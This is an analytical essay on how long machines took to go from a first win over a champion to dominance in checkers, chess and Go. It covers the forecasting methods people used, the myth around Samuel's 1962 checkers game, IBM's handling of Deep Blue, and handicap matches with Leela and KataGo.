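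Chinook lost seven of its 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only one of 196 in 1994 and 1995 combined. At its last tournament, the 1996 U.S. championship, it finished "miles ahead" of the strongest humans, according to the university.

Tinsley's death is part of the reason Chinook went from first win to dominance in four years. His rivals were much weaker than he was, so the standard Chinook had to exceed dropped in 1995. If he had stayed healthy, the two might have kept drawing for years, with no way to tell which was better.

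If full victory means solving the game, the gap in checkers was much longer. Schaeffer's team first tried to solve checkers in 1997, failed, and put the project on hold until 2001. By 2005 they had computed perfect play for 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. They finished the proof in 2007, 15 years after the machine's first win against Tinsley.

### Where the count begins

When judging AlphaGo, Schaeffer cited the eight years in chess between computers regularly beating grandmasters and Kasparov losing a match. The gap was only 15 months if counted from Deep Blue's first win in a game against Kasparov, and it could be counted from several other points.

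| Starting point | Date | Time to the match win of May 1997 | Time to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete chess program | 1957 | 40 years | 49 years |
| First tournament win over a grandmaster | November 1988 | 8½ years | 18 years |
| Regular wins over grandmasters | 1989 | 8 years | 17 years |
| First blitz win over Kasparov | 1992 | 5 years | 14 years |
| First win over Kasparov at 25 minutes a side | 1994 | 3 years | 12 years |
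| First win over Kasparov at classical limits | February 1996 | 15 months | 10 years |

The grandmaster in the second row is Larsen, whom UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) calls a onetime contender for the world title. Schaeffer's starting point was sensible, because a first win over a player of that rank is more like AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui than a first win over Kasparov is. The comparison still failed, because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after it beat Fan Hui.

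Checkers, Schaeffer's own game, would have given an even longer delay. The program PAASLOW beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in May 1977, and Chinook took the world title 17 years later. Adding 17 years to the date of AlphaGo's win over Fan gives 2032. But hardly anyone worked on championship-level checkers programs during the 1980s, and the Chinook project started only in 1989. Counting only the years of serious work reduces the delay to about five years.

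The same correction makes the 15-month gap between Deep Blue's two matches more informative than its length suggests. During that time, IBM had a full-time team working on the machine and a champion willing to play again. If no rematch had been likely after the first win, an observer would have had less reason to expect another result so soon.

### Extending a trend

A forecaster can measure how fast machines are improving at the game itself instead of choosing past cases to compare. If a program is g ranks below the champion and gains r ranks a year, it should catch up in g/r years. The first win is then only one more data point in that trend.

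Nick Bostrom used this method for Go in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and he estimated that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A dan is a rank for strong players, and a difference of one rank between amateurs is worth roughly one handicap stone. His estimate implies a gap of about ten ranks.

Counting ranks probably made the gap look larger than it was. Professional ranks are closer together in strength than amateur ones, so a program improving at a steady rate passes through them faster.

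Handicaps are a better measure. The handicap programs needed against professionals fell from nine stones in 2008 to three in 2013, a rate of 1.2 stones a year. At that rate, the last three stones would have taken another two and a half years, until late 2015 or early 2016. AlphaGo beat Fan without a handicap in October 2015.

This agreement is partly luck, because the rate comes from two results against different professionals, neither of whom was the best in the world. An earlier pair of results gives a much slower rate. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes games from late 1997 in which three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 stones. The handicap fell from 11 stones in 1997 to nine in 2008, or less than a fifth of a stone a year. Someone projecting that rate forward in 2008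 would have expected to wait another 50 years.

The trainees were weaker than the professional of 2008, so the true rate was somewhat higher. But most of the difference comes from the change of method in 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. A trend is a useful guide only while programmers keep using the method behind it, and Go programmers changed methods again when DeepMind and others added neural networks.

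Bostrom's estimate missed for that reason and because Google put far more people and computers into Go than anyone had before. The trend had also become harder to read, since Brundage notes that the best programs' progress on a Go server slowed for a few years after 2011, then sped up again shortly before DeepMind's announcement. Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was only a year off, but he might well have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

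Forecasters who relied on their judgement of the method did no better. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had also expected a wait of about ten years. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, the columnist admitted that their own earlier prediction of 2035 was wrong. Rapid progress had seemed impossible because programmers could not extract what expert players knew, but AlphaGo learned from the experts' games instead.

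### How long machines took to cross the human range

A machine's first win over a champion comes near the end of a much longer period of improvement. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measured how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human.

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best human | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
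| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |

The starting dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on Moravec's graph, which rates a 1957 machine at about 800 without giving a source. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and calls them somewhat unreliable. It has only weak evidence that Samuel's program had reached at least beginner level by 1956, including a report that a demonstration raised IBM's share price. But errors of several years would not change the finding that machines took decades to cross the human range.

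The end date for chess is also debatable because a machine can be rated above every human without being dominant. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess programs, above Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating. Even if ratings from the two lists were comparable, a 51-point lead would give Rybka an expected score of 0.57 per game, making it only a slight favourite.

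By July 2020 the top program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. At that pace, machines would have led Kasparov's 2006 rating by 400 points in about 2013. If dominance requires that 400-point lead, chess took about 17 years to get there from the first win, instead of the ten years given by the looser test. In 1996 Marsland predicted that computers would beat every human by February 2006, which fits the looser test quite well.

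#### Whether the top of the range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the differences between humans, and that the gap between an average person and a genius would be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine climbing that scale would therefore pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability very quickly. If this were true of games, a machine would dominate almost immediately after its first win over a champion.

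Hardware alone had raised AlphaGo's rating a lot, which similarly suggested to Brundage that humans occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill. He thought that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, with faster computers, the program might have jumped from amateur to superhuman in one step. He also pointed to Atari video games, where programs were near human level only around 2014 and 2015, but by early 2016 had an average score about six times the human one.

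Grace's figures are evidence against a narrow range of human skill, since a machine can take 49 years to get from beginner to champion. But the figures depend on when people started. Researchers worked on chess from the 1950s, so programs improved at the pace of the hardware. The Atari programs arrived when fast hardware was already available, and they made a similar improvement in a couple of years.

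The wait after a first win depends only on how fast machines improve at the top of the skill range, which chess ratings can roughly show. Machines gained 53 points a year between 1957, when they were rated 800, and 1990, when Deep Thought was rated 2552. They then gained 22 points a year until 2006, when Rybka was rated 2902. On these figures, the last sixth of the rating range took a third of the time.

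However, the Swedish list covers programs for personal computers, and Deep Blue was never on it. If the climb ended in 1997, when Deep Blue was about level with Kasparov, the last sixth of the climb took seven of the 40 years, which is close to a sixth of the time. Either way, chess programs did not improve faster as they approached the champion's level. They passed him after a few years because only a few hundred rating points were left.

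### Which past cases to use

Every new case belongs to many reference classes, which often lead to different forecasts. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose a forecaster had looked for the typical delay between a first win and a match win just after Deep Blue's first win in February 1996. There was no delay in backgammon and a 20-month delay in checkers, while in Othello nearly 16 years had passed without a match. Checkers would have been the best guide, because it also had a funded team and a willing champion, and the forecaster would have predicted a match win in October 1997. But choosing checkers would have required knowing about these conditions, which are much of the explanation for why a machine wins.

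A forecaster today could choose to look only at the games since 2016, in which programs learned largely by playing against themselves. In Go, shogi and Stratego, dominance came within 14 months of the first win. But StarCraft II is also in this group, and AlphaStar had not reached dominance when DeepMind ended the project.

The builders' choices also shorten the recorded delays. Schaeffer's team took up checkers because it was simpler than chess, and a company that can test its program in private usually challenges a champion only when it expects a good result. Games in which machines are far from winning don't produce a first win, so they aren't in the table. The recorded delays therefore come from games that researchers thought they could win, and may underestimate the delay in a game chosen for its difficulty.

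Seven games in the table have a date for dominance, and their median wait is four years, the figure for checkers. This median is too low because it leaves out games that machines don't yet dominate, and the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. StarCraft II, for example, has now gone eight years since the win over MaNa. With so few cases, including it as a wait of at least eight years raises the median to at least six.

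Redating Othello has the opposite effect. If Cerf was right in 1981, the gap in Othello was seven months rather than 17 years, and the median for the seven finished games falls from four years to 14 months, the gap in Go.

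## How sponsors, the press and researchers passed the results on

A forecaster who collects past cases depends on what the organisers announced, how reporters interpreted it and what later writers repeated. In checkers, these accounts were badly wrong. Because of a single game in 1962, many educated people believed for about thirty years that machines had already won.

### Samuel's program and Robert Nealey

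Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote his checkers program in the 1950s to study how machines could learn. It appeared on television on 24 February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had it shown to shareholders and predicted the share price would rise 15 points, which it did, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Most of that account comes from Schaeffer's book *One Jump Ahead*.

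In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were editing the first collection of papers on artificial intelligence. They asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game, so he looked for a strong opponent. For reasons that are no longer clear, he chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut.

IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". But he first won the state title in 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won it. He did not enter the U.S. championship and seems to have built his reputation by beating local players. Schaeffer and Lake put his highest rank one class below master.

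The game was level until Nealey's 16th move. A checkers piece that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king, which can also move backward, so good players keep a few pieces on their back row to block the way. Nealey moved the last of these pieces, which gave the program a king, and got nothing in return. Schaeffer later checked the position with Chinook, and a search of only 11 half-moves found a forced win for Samuel's program.

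On move 25 the program made a similar mistake. It weakened its own back row, which gave Nealey a chance to get a king and draw, but he missed it and soon lost. Samuel and Nealey, the two people best placed to judge the game, both overrated the program's play. Samuel marked the 25th move as a masterstroke in his notes. Nealey thought the machine had played the ending "without one misstep", and said that no human had given him such a hard endgame since 1954.

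Nealey played a return match of six games the following year, posting his moves to IBM on cards for more than five months. He won one game and drew five. The score was 3½–2½, the same margin by which Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, though Schaeffer and Lake call it a decisive victory. Over all seven games, Nealey and the program were level, so the 1962 result was a fair sign that the program could compete with him. It looked like a win over a leading player because of how IBM described Nealey.

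A much harder test came in 1966, when IBM helped pay for the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that both men also play the program. The program lost four games to each of them, "rather easily" in Schaeffer's words.

The sources disagree slightly about these games. Schaeffer and Lake date them to 1965, as does Samuel in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*. Samuel writes that Hellman won four games by mail but only drew a hurried game at the board, and that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten the program twice. The program does not beat a leading player in any of these accounts.

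### From one win to a solved game

Samuel was open about all of this. He published his paper in IBM's own research journal in November 1967, and in its summary he described the program as "still unable to outplay checker masters". Ten years later his program played one from Duke University over the telephone. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) wrote that neither program had yet beaten the very best human players. In private letters he apologised for the belief that he had solved checkers, and admitted that he did not know how to make the program good enough to play the world champion.

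Popular writers told a different story. The University of Alberta account collects these examples:

| Year | Writer | Claim | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Lynn Steen, *Science News* | Computers can play checkers by looking "all the way to the end of the game" | Nobody could do this from the starting position, and the proof came only in 2007 |
| 1978 | Clark Whelton, *Horizon* | Computers had "long since been unbeatable" at checkers | The Duke program had lost a match to the grandmaster Elbert Lowder nine months earlier |
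| 1979 | Thomas Hoover, *Omni* | Computers became unbeatable "several years ago" | Samuel had written the opposite in 1977 |
| 1979 | Richard Restak, *The Brain: The Last Frontier* | An improved version of Samuel's program was beating champions | Samuel was still using his 1970 version in 1977 |
| 1980 | Martin Gardner, *Scientific American* | The Duke program's builders ranked it about tenth in the world | The team had accepted a $5,000 match against the champion, Marion Tinsley, and then withdrawn |

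Gardner was at least reporting someone's estimate of a real program. The others had claimed that a program was better than every player because it had won once against a local champion. Steen went further and described checkers as a game that computers could calculate completely.

Richard Bellman forecast in 1965 that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years. He based this on his own method, dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its later stages first. Schaeffer puts the forecast at the head of this list, but it does not belong there. Bellman's article, which Haworth (2020) reprints in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, mentions Samuel's program as the most successful so far but not the game against Nealey.

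Bellman noticed that captures and moves by ordinary pieces cannot be undone. Positions can therefore be sorted into groups, mainly by how many ordinary pieces remain, and play never returns to a group it has left. A computer could solve the last groups first and use those answers to solve the groups before them, working back toward the start. Bellman assumed that anyone could recognise the result once five or more kings were on the board, and expected bigger computers to make this assumption unnecessary. His method was sensible, and Schaeffer's team later built its endgame tables by working backward too, but he was far too optimistic about how soon computers could carry it out.

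Schaeffer and Lake, who were correcting the record, nevertheless present his forecast as a result of the Nealey game and misprint his name as "Bellin".

Nealey's reputation also kept growing. The Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes him as the reigning state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Samuel's Checkers Player* reports that the program beat one of America's best players. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, *Samuel's Checkers Program*, credit it with championship-level play in 1959, three years before it played Nealey.

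IBM has become more careful. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record against humans "mixed". "Mixed" is still generous, since the program won none of the later games that Schaeffer and Samuel describe.

The story also reached people who gave out research money. At a conference in 1992, Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his request to study artificial intelligence through checkers. The member's answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Yet that same year, Tinsley beat Chinook, the strongest checkers program in the world. The anecdote is Schaeffer's own, and the agency may have had other reasons for the rejection.

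### Why researchers moved to chess

Schaeffer and Lake blame the Nealey game for the field's move to chess, and the University of Alberta says researchers largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. If so, a real victory in checkers came later partly because one had already been falsely reported.

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), gives several other reasons for the popularity of chess. The title refers to the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. Chess was famous and intellectually prestigious, and many early computer scientists played it. It also had a standard notation, many recorded games, numerical ratings and regular tournaments. Researchers could feed old games into a program and measure its progress every year, which was useful in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

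Most of these advantages existed before 1962. Claude Shannon published the first paper on chess programming in 1950, and a complete chess program was running by 1957. Researchers therefore cannot have taken up chess because of the Nealey game, though it may well be why so few of them returned to checkers.

Ensmenger argues that tournaments then changed what chess researchers worked on. Fast search won games, so programmers improved it and mostly abandoned attempts to imitate human thinking. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies.

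### What a sponsor controls

By the time of Deep Blue, these contests were worth a lot of money to a sponsor. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM estimated that the 1996 match brought it more than $250 million in free favourable advertising, and the 1997 rematch $500 million. The company's shares rose more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game of the rematch and more than $10 by its end, to a new high.

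Both advertising figures come from IBM and may be inflated, but even a tenth of the 1997 figure would be about 45 times the $1.1 million prize fund. IBM made its 1996 estimate after a match its machine lost. A company can therefore profit from challenging a champion without expecting to win, as long as the contest is close enough to be exciting.

IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the organiser of the rematch, so it paid even the officials who were supposed to be neutral. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' honesty, but they thought Kasparov's complaint had some merit. They also noted that the arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

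IBM also decided how much outsiders could learn about the machine. It prepared in secret and, by its own account, developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy. After Kasparov lost the second game, his team asked for the printouts that recorded how Deep Blue had chosen its moves. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) reports that IBM first refused, then offered to publish the printouts after the match. Once the appeals board became involved, IBM agreed to show the game 2 printouts to Ken Thompson, an independent computer scientist. Two members of Kasparov's camp wrote that Thompson had still not received them during the third game. Kasparov said weeks later that he was still waiting for the complete set.

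Organisers can also choose a convenient opponent. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. Artificial intelligence researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and the program MacHack, which won. A professional bulletin announced the result with a headline that ended "the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". The story became a favourite, although Dreyfus had never claimed to play well and, as Ensmenger points out, the result had no bearing on his wider criticism of the field.

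### Results that nobody sees

DeepMind waited 110 days to announce that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and kept AlphaStar's two match wins secret for five and six weeks. Korzekwa notes that in early November 2018, when someone asked whether people could play against AlphaStar that day, the project's leader, Oriol Vinyals, replied that it was "still a bit early in the research". AlphaStar beat its first professional less than six weeks later.

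A delay in announcing a result can have ordinary causes, such as the time needed to write up the work. But a company that plays in private can also keep a defeat to itself. If it does, forecasters see a selection of results that favours the machine.

Suppose that a strong program would win 60 per cent of its short matches against professionals and a weak one 20 per cent. If a company announces a match beforehand and its program wins, the result favours "strong" over "weak" by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. Now suppose that the company can play up to three different professionals in private and announce only a win. The chance that it will have a win to announce is

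1 − (1 − p)^3

which comes to 94 per cent for the strong program and 49 per cent for the weak one. The same announcement now favours "strong" by less than 2 to 1. With ten private matches the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1, and the news of a win says almost nothing about the program's strength.

Nothing suggests that DeepMind hid a defeat of this kind. It had an outside referee at the games with Fan, and the two informal games AlphaGo lost became public with the rest. But a forecaster who hears of a private win should ask how many other matches the company played and whether it would have reported a loss.

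Announcing a match in advance largely prevents selective reporting, because people will notice if the result never appears. The public knew about AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol before it began, so its loss in the fourth game was as public as its wins. AlphaStar also lost publicly, in a live game against MaNa in January 2019.

### Records that stop after a win

A sponsor can also make a machine look stronger by retiring it at the right moment. After the 1997 rematch, Kasparov publicly challenged IBM to ten more games that autumn, the winner to take the whole prize. He wanted an independent organiser and the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance. He also offered to play for the world championship, according to Bloomfield and Vurdubakis.

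Kasparov's rematch with IBM's Deep Blue never took place. In September 1997 The Independent ran a report headed "Deep Blue quits while ahead", and IBM took the machine apart. Only a weaker version, Deep Blue Junior, went on playing. IBM had little commercial reason to accept Kasparov's challenge, since a second win would have been smaller news than the first and a loss would have weakened the publicity from the first win.

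If a company keeps challenging a champion until its machine wins and then stops, the machine's last result is likely to be a win even if the machine is weaker than the champion. If a machine has a one in four chance of winning each match and its owner is willing to play up to three, the chance that its record ends with a win is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. For a machine exactly as good as the champion, in matches that cannot be tied, the chance is seven in eight.

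Kasparov played three matches against Deep Blue and its predecessor. He won 2–0 in 1989 and 4–2 in 1996, then lost 3½–2½ in 1997, scoring 8½ points out of 14 overall. The total is an unfair measure of Deep Blue, because IBM had rebuilt the machine and the last match is the best evidence of the final version's strength. Still, the total shows how much Deep Blue's reputation depends on the six games of 1997, after which IBM decided not to play another match.

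Samuel's machine kept playing after its 1962 win, and Samuel published its later losses. Public accounts still ended with the win, because the losses didn't cause the same sensation.

The press likewise gave Deep Blue's wins much more attention than its losses. When Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, his third win in a row against the machine, Schaeffer and Plaat found the media rather nonchalant. But Deep Blue's win the next day set off "an avalanche of media attention".

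### Human against machine

Newsweek's cover for the rematch read "The Brain's Last Stand". The Guardian's headline after Kasparov's defeat called it a "giant step for computerkind", and The New York Times called Kasparov "Humanity's Champ". The interview Horgan conducted in 1996 also begins by describing "a classic match of man versus machine".

In a sociological study of this coverage, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis found that commentators often compared the IBM computers to monsters and sounded more anxious than celebratory. After a program knocked Kasparov out of a fast tournament in 1994, a writer in The Times wondered what that implied "for the rest of the herd". Kasparov encouraged such talk. Before the rematch, he told USA Today that superior brains keep humans in charge of the planet, and asked what would happen if a machine challenged that superiority in chess.

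IBM's website said the match was "not about competition between people and machines", but the company still benefited from the drama. More than 300 journalists received accreditation, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought IBM's publicity department "milked this event for all it was worth".

The drama encouraged people to read too much into the result. If people saw Kasparov as playing for humanity, a narrow win over him could sound like full victory over all human players.

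The dramatic coverage also left out the people on the machine's side. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis noticed that many published pictures cropped out the IBM scientist who sat opposite Kasparov and moved Deep Blue's pieces. The rules allowed the operator to offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the computer. Before the second game in 1996, IBM's staff misplaced the file containing Deep Blue's opening moves, so the machine had to improvise, and it lost. In the fourth game the machine broke down, which a chess correspondent put down to "stress", and technicians spent 15 minutes repairing it.

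The American grandmaster Nick de Firmian, whom IBM had secretly recruited for the rematch, later wrote that he had set the opening moves for both of Deep Blue's wins, and that they gave the machine a large advantage before it had begun to "think". He had an interest in stressing his own part, and the machine still had to play the rest of each game. But if the win was the joint work of a machine and a team of engineers and grandmasters, its value as a forecast depended on somebody keeping such a team together, and IBM did not. Kasparov also had help, including advisers and three computers in his hotel suite.

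#### The Mechanical Turk

After game 2, Kasparov suggested that humans might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves, a suspicion about chess machines that was more than two centuries old. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure in Turkish dress with a strong human player hidden in its cabinet. It toured for 84 years and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Before each performance, its later owner, Johann Maelzel, opened the cabinet doors and held up a candle to show the audience the wheels inside.

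Nobody has found evidence of such a trick in 1997. But when an organiser withholds the printouts, the audience, like Maelzel's, can see only what the organiser chooses to show.

#### AlphaGo in 2016

Headlines about AlphaGo repeated some of the themes of 1997. Two 2016 articles mentioned earlier, by Le Roux and Conn, were titled *Game over?* and *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* Scientific American announced the result against Fan as *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Fan was the European champion, so the headline was accurate, unlike IBM's description of Nealey. But hundreds of Asian professionals were stronger, and a reader who knew nothing about Go could easily have taken "champion" to mean the best player in the world.

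Later accounts put more emphasis on the method. The Computer History Museum presents AlphaGo's win as an example of the rise of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor, called the match with Lee Sedol China's "Sputnik moment" and believed it led the country to invest billions of dollars in AI research. In checkers, by contrast, news of a win had persuaded people that no work remained.

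### What the publicity paid for

The prospect of publicity also led sponsors to fund many of the contests that showed what machines could and could not do. The games that Samuel's program lost to Hellman and Oldbury are the clearest evidence against the myth that checkers had been solved. The two men played the program because IBM was helping to fund their match against each other. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the coverage in 1996 made a chess rematch "inevitable". Without a rematch, people could have gone on believing for years that Kasparov had worked out how to beat computers. Othello had no rich sponsor, and 17 years passed before it had a comparable test.

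Publicity also attracts critics. Chess players on the internet found the draw that Kasparov had missed in game 2 of the 1997 rematch. DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar's games with its announcement, and people immediately began arguing about whether the matches had been fair. The company soon qualified its claims about the program's speed. Samuel's game with Nealey was in print from 1963, but far fewer people were able or inclined to check it, and the mistake on move 25 seems to have gone unmentioned until Schaeffer's book in 1997.

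Sponsors have more reason to pay for another match after a loss than after a win. IBM financed a rematch after Deep Blue lost to Kasparov, which tested whether he was still the better player. The company declined to hold another after Deep Blue won in May 1997, so the belief that the machine was now better went untested. Other sponsors later paid for champions to play different programs, and Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. Computers had become faster in those nine years, so his loss could not settle how good Deep Blue had been.

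## Whether beating the champion settled the matter

Deep Blue's win in its rematch with Kasparov on 11 May 1997 looks like another intermediate stage rather than full victory in chess. The best players continued to play against programs for another nine years, and at first they drew. Anyone who counts a match win as full victory could still date it to that rematch.

### Chess matches from 2002 to 2006

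| Date | Match | Score, human–program | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik v Deep Fritz | 4–4 | Kramnik practised for months against a copy and could adjourn long games overnight |
| Early 2003 | Kasparov v Deep Junior | 3–3 | Classical time limits, $1 million prize fund |
| November 2003 | Kasparov v X3D Fritz | 2–2 | Kasparov wore 3D glasses and spoke his moves aloud |
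| June 2005 | Michael Adams v Hydra | ½–5½ | Classical time limits, no copy to practise against |
| November–December 2006 | Kramnik v Deep Fritz | 2–4 | Kramnik had a copy beforehand and could see the program's opening book during play |

Between them, Kramnik and Kasparov scored 9 points out of 18 in the first three matches. Kramnik had much better terms in 2002 than Kasparov had in 1997, because the makers of Deep Fritz stopped changing the program well before the match. He won two early games with quiet anti-computer play, but blundered in game 5. In game 6 he gave up a piece for an attack, which is risky against a program, and resigned a position he could probably have drawn. In the last game against Deep Junior, Kasparov had a reasonably good position but offered a draw because he was afraid of making a mistake.

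The balance shifted toward the machines in October 2004, when three programs beat three grandmasters 8½–3½ in Bilbao, Spain. Hydra, which ran on special hardware, scored 3½ points out of four. Fritz scored the same on a laptop from a department store, and in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005), the British grandmaster John Nunn was more impressed by Fritz's result.

Adams, ranked seventh in the world, lost five of his six games against Hydra. The chess writer Mig Greengard noticed that Adams had lost without blundering, which had been rare when machines beat grandmasters before. Greengard also thought Adams had prepared poorly, and pointed out that humans using laptops had recently beaten Hydra in another tournament.

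By the Elo formula, a score of 5½ out of six implies a rating more than 400 points above the opponent's, which would put Hydra above 3000. Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, objected that a score of 55 out of 60 would give the same figure, though it would be much stronger evidence. After allowing for the small number of games, he rated Hydra's performance at about 2850 and Deep Blue's in 1997 at 2806.

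Kramnik's second match was closer than Adams's. He drew four games and lost two, one of them because he overlooked a checkmate on the next move in a level position. In the first game he reached a favourable endgame, and Müller (2020) writes in *Historical riddle* that nobody has established whether he could have won it. He needed a win in the last game, chose a sharp opening and lost. The program won the match 4–2, the score by which Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996.

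Adams and Kramnik scored a combined 2½ points out of 12, which puts the programs about 230 Elo points ahead. That figure is rough because the two matches involved different players and programs, but it is a clear change from the tied matches of 2002 and 2003. The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz on 21 November 2005.

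Shahade (2006), in *Fritz Wins Match 4:2*, called machines big favourites under current conditions and wondered whether a grandmaster would ever be the favourite again. Shahade thought longer games or matches might level the chances somewhat. So machines became dominant in chess around 2005 or 2006, eight or nine years after Deep Blue's match win, and even then some people thought the matter was open to doubt.

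By 2006, an ordinary computer could also beat a champion. Deep Fritz ran on two Intel processors that year and examined eight million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. By the formula that Deep Thought's builders used, a program that much slower should be about 360 rating points weaker. Deep Fritz nevertheless did slightly better against Kramnik than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so its programmers had found other ways to make it stronger. In 2009, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

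### Chess games with pieces missing

After 2006, sponsors lost interest in big matches on even terms. David Levy had already proposed handicap matches when Adams lost. He told ChessBase that once "the gladiator will always be eaten by the lion", organisers should give the human an extra pawn, speed up the games until the contest was fair, and increase the handicap as programs improved.

Handicap games also measure how far ahead a machine is when it would win every game on even terms. Its lead, in pawns or pieces, is the handicap that brings its score down to about 50%.

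In 2008 the program Rybka narrowly lost to Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, when it started a pawn down. In 2020 the program Komodo started without a knight against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1. Since then, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned by playing itself, for these handicap games. Their versions keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

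| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | A knight | Classical | Behind 4–3 with one game left |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9½–4½ |
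| November 2025 | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | A queen, while Xiong lacks a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose the match in which Leela started without a rook. Nakamura also had the white pieces in eight of its 14 games. But he drew a match in which Leela started without its queen, at even faster time limits.

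The queen-for-knight games began as an open challenge, offering $300 to the first titled player to score more than half over 30 games. Grandmasters and international masters played over 400 games at the slower permitted time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong had a winning score, after losing more games than he won on his first day. That report was also written by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers. He is an interested party, but anyone can look up the moves online.

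Slower games help the human a great deal. Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster, lost six and drew four of ten blitz games at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Liang's overall score as one win, seven draws and six losses, so he lost none of the other four games. Benjamin, who had once trained Deep Blue, played an eight-game match at classical time limits. He led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

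The Jerusalem games allow a rough comparison between slow and blitz play. At rook odds, Leela's results there correspond to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 for its blitz results against the world's top 50 players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that humans play about 600 points better at the slower time limit. It estimates that a fair opponent in a classical game would be rated about 2400 if Leela starts without a rook and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

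If that estimate is right, a player rated 2800 should still score about 0.76 points a game against Leela with an extra knight and plenty of time. In slow chess, then, the best machine's lead over the best humans is worth more than the pawn of 2008 but less than a knight. Blitz requires a much larger handicap, and even a rook was not enough for Nakamura.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, although Ke lost the first game by only half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind then retired the program from competition.

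The machine's record ended with a win, as Deep Blue's had, but results from other programs soon added evidence. ELF OpenGo, from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the top 30. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, later beat ELF OpenGo and became many players' usual tool for analysing their own games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports both results.

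#### Two stones for the world's best player

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo to mark the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He said humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

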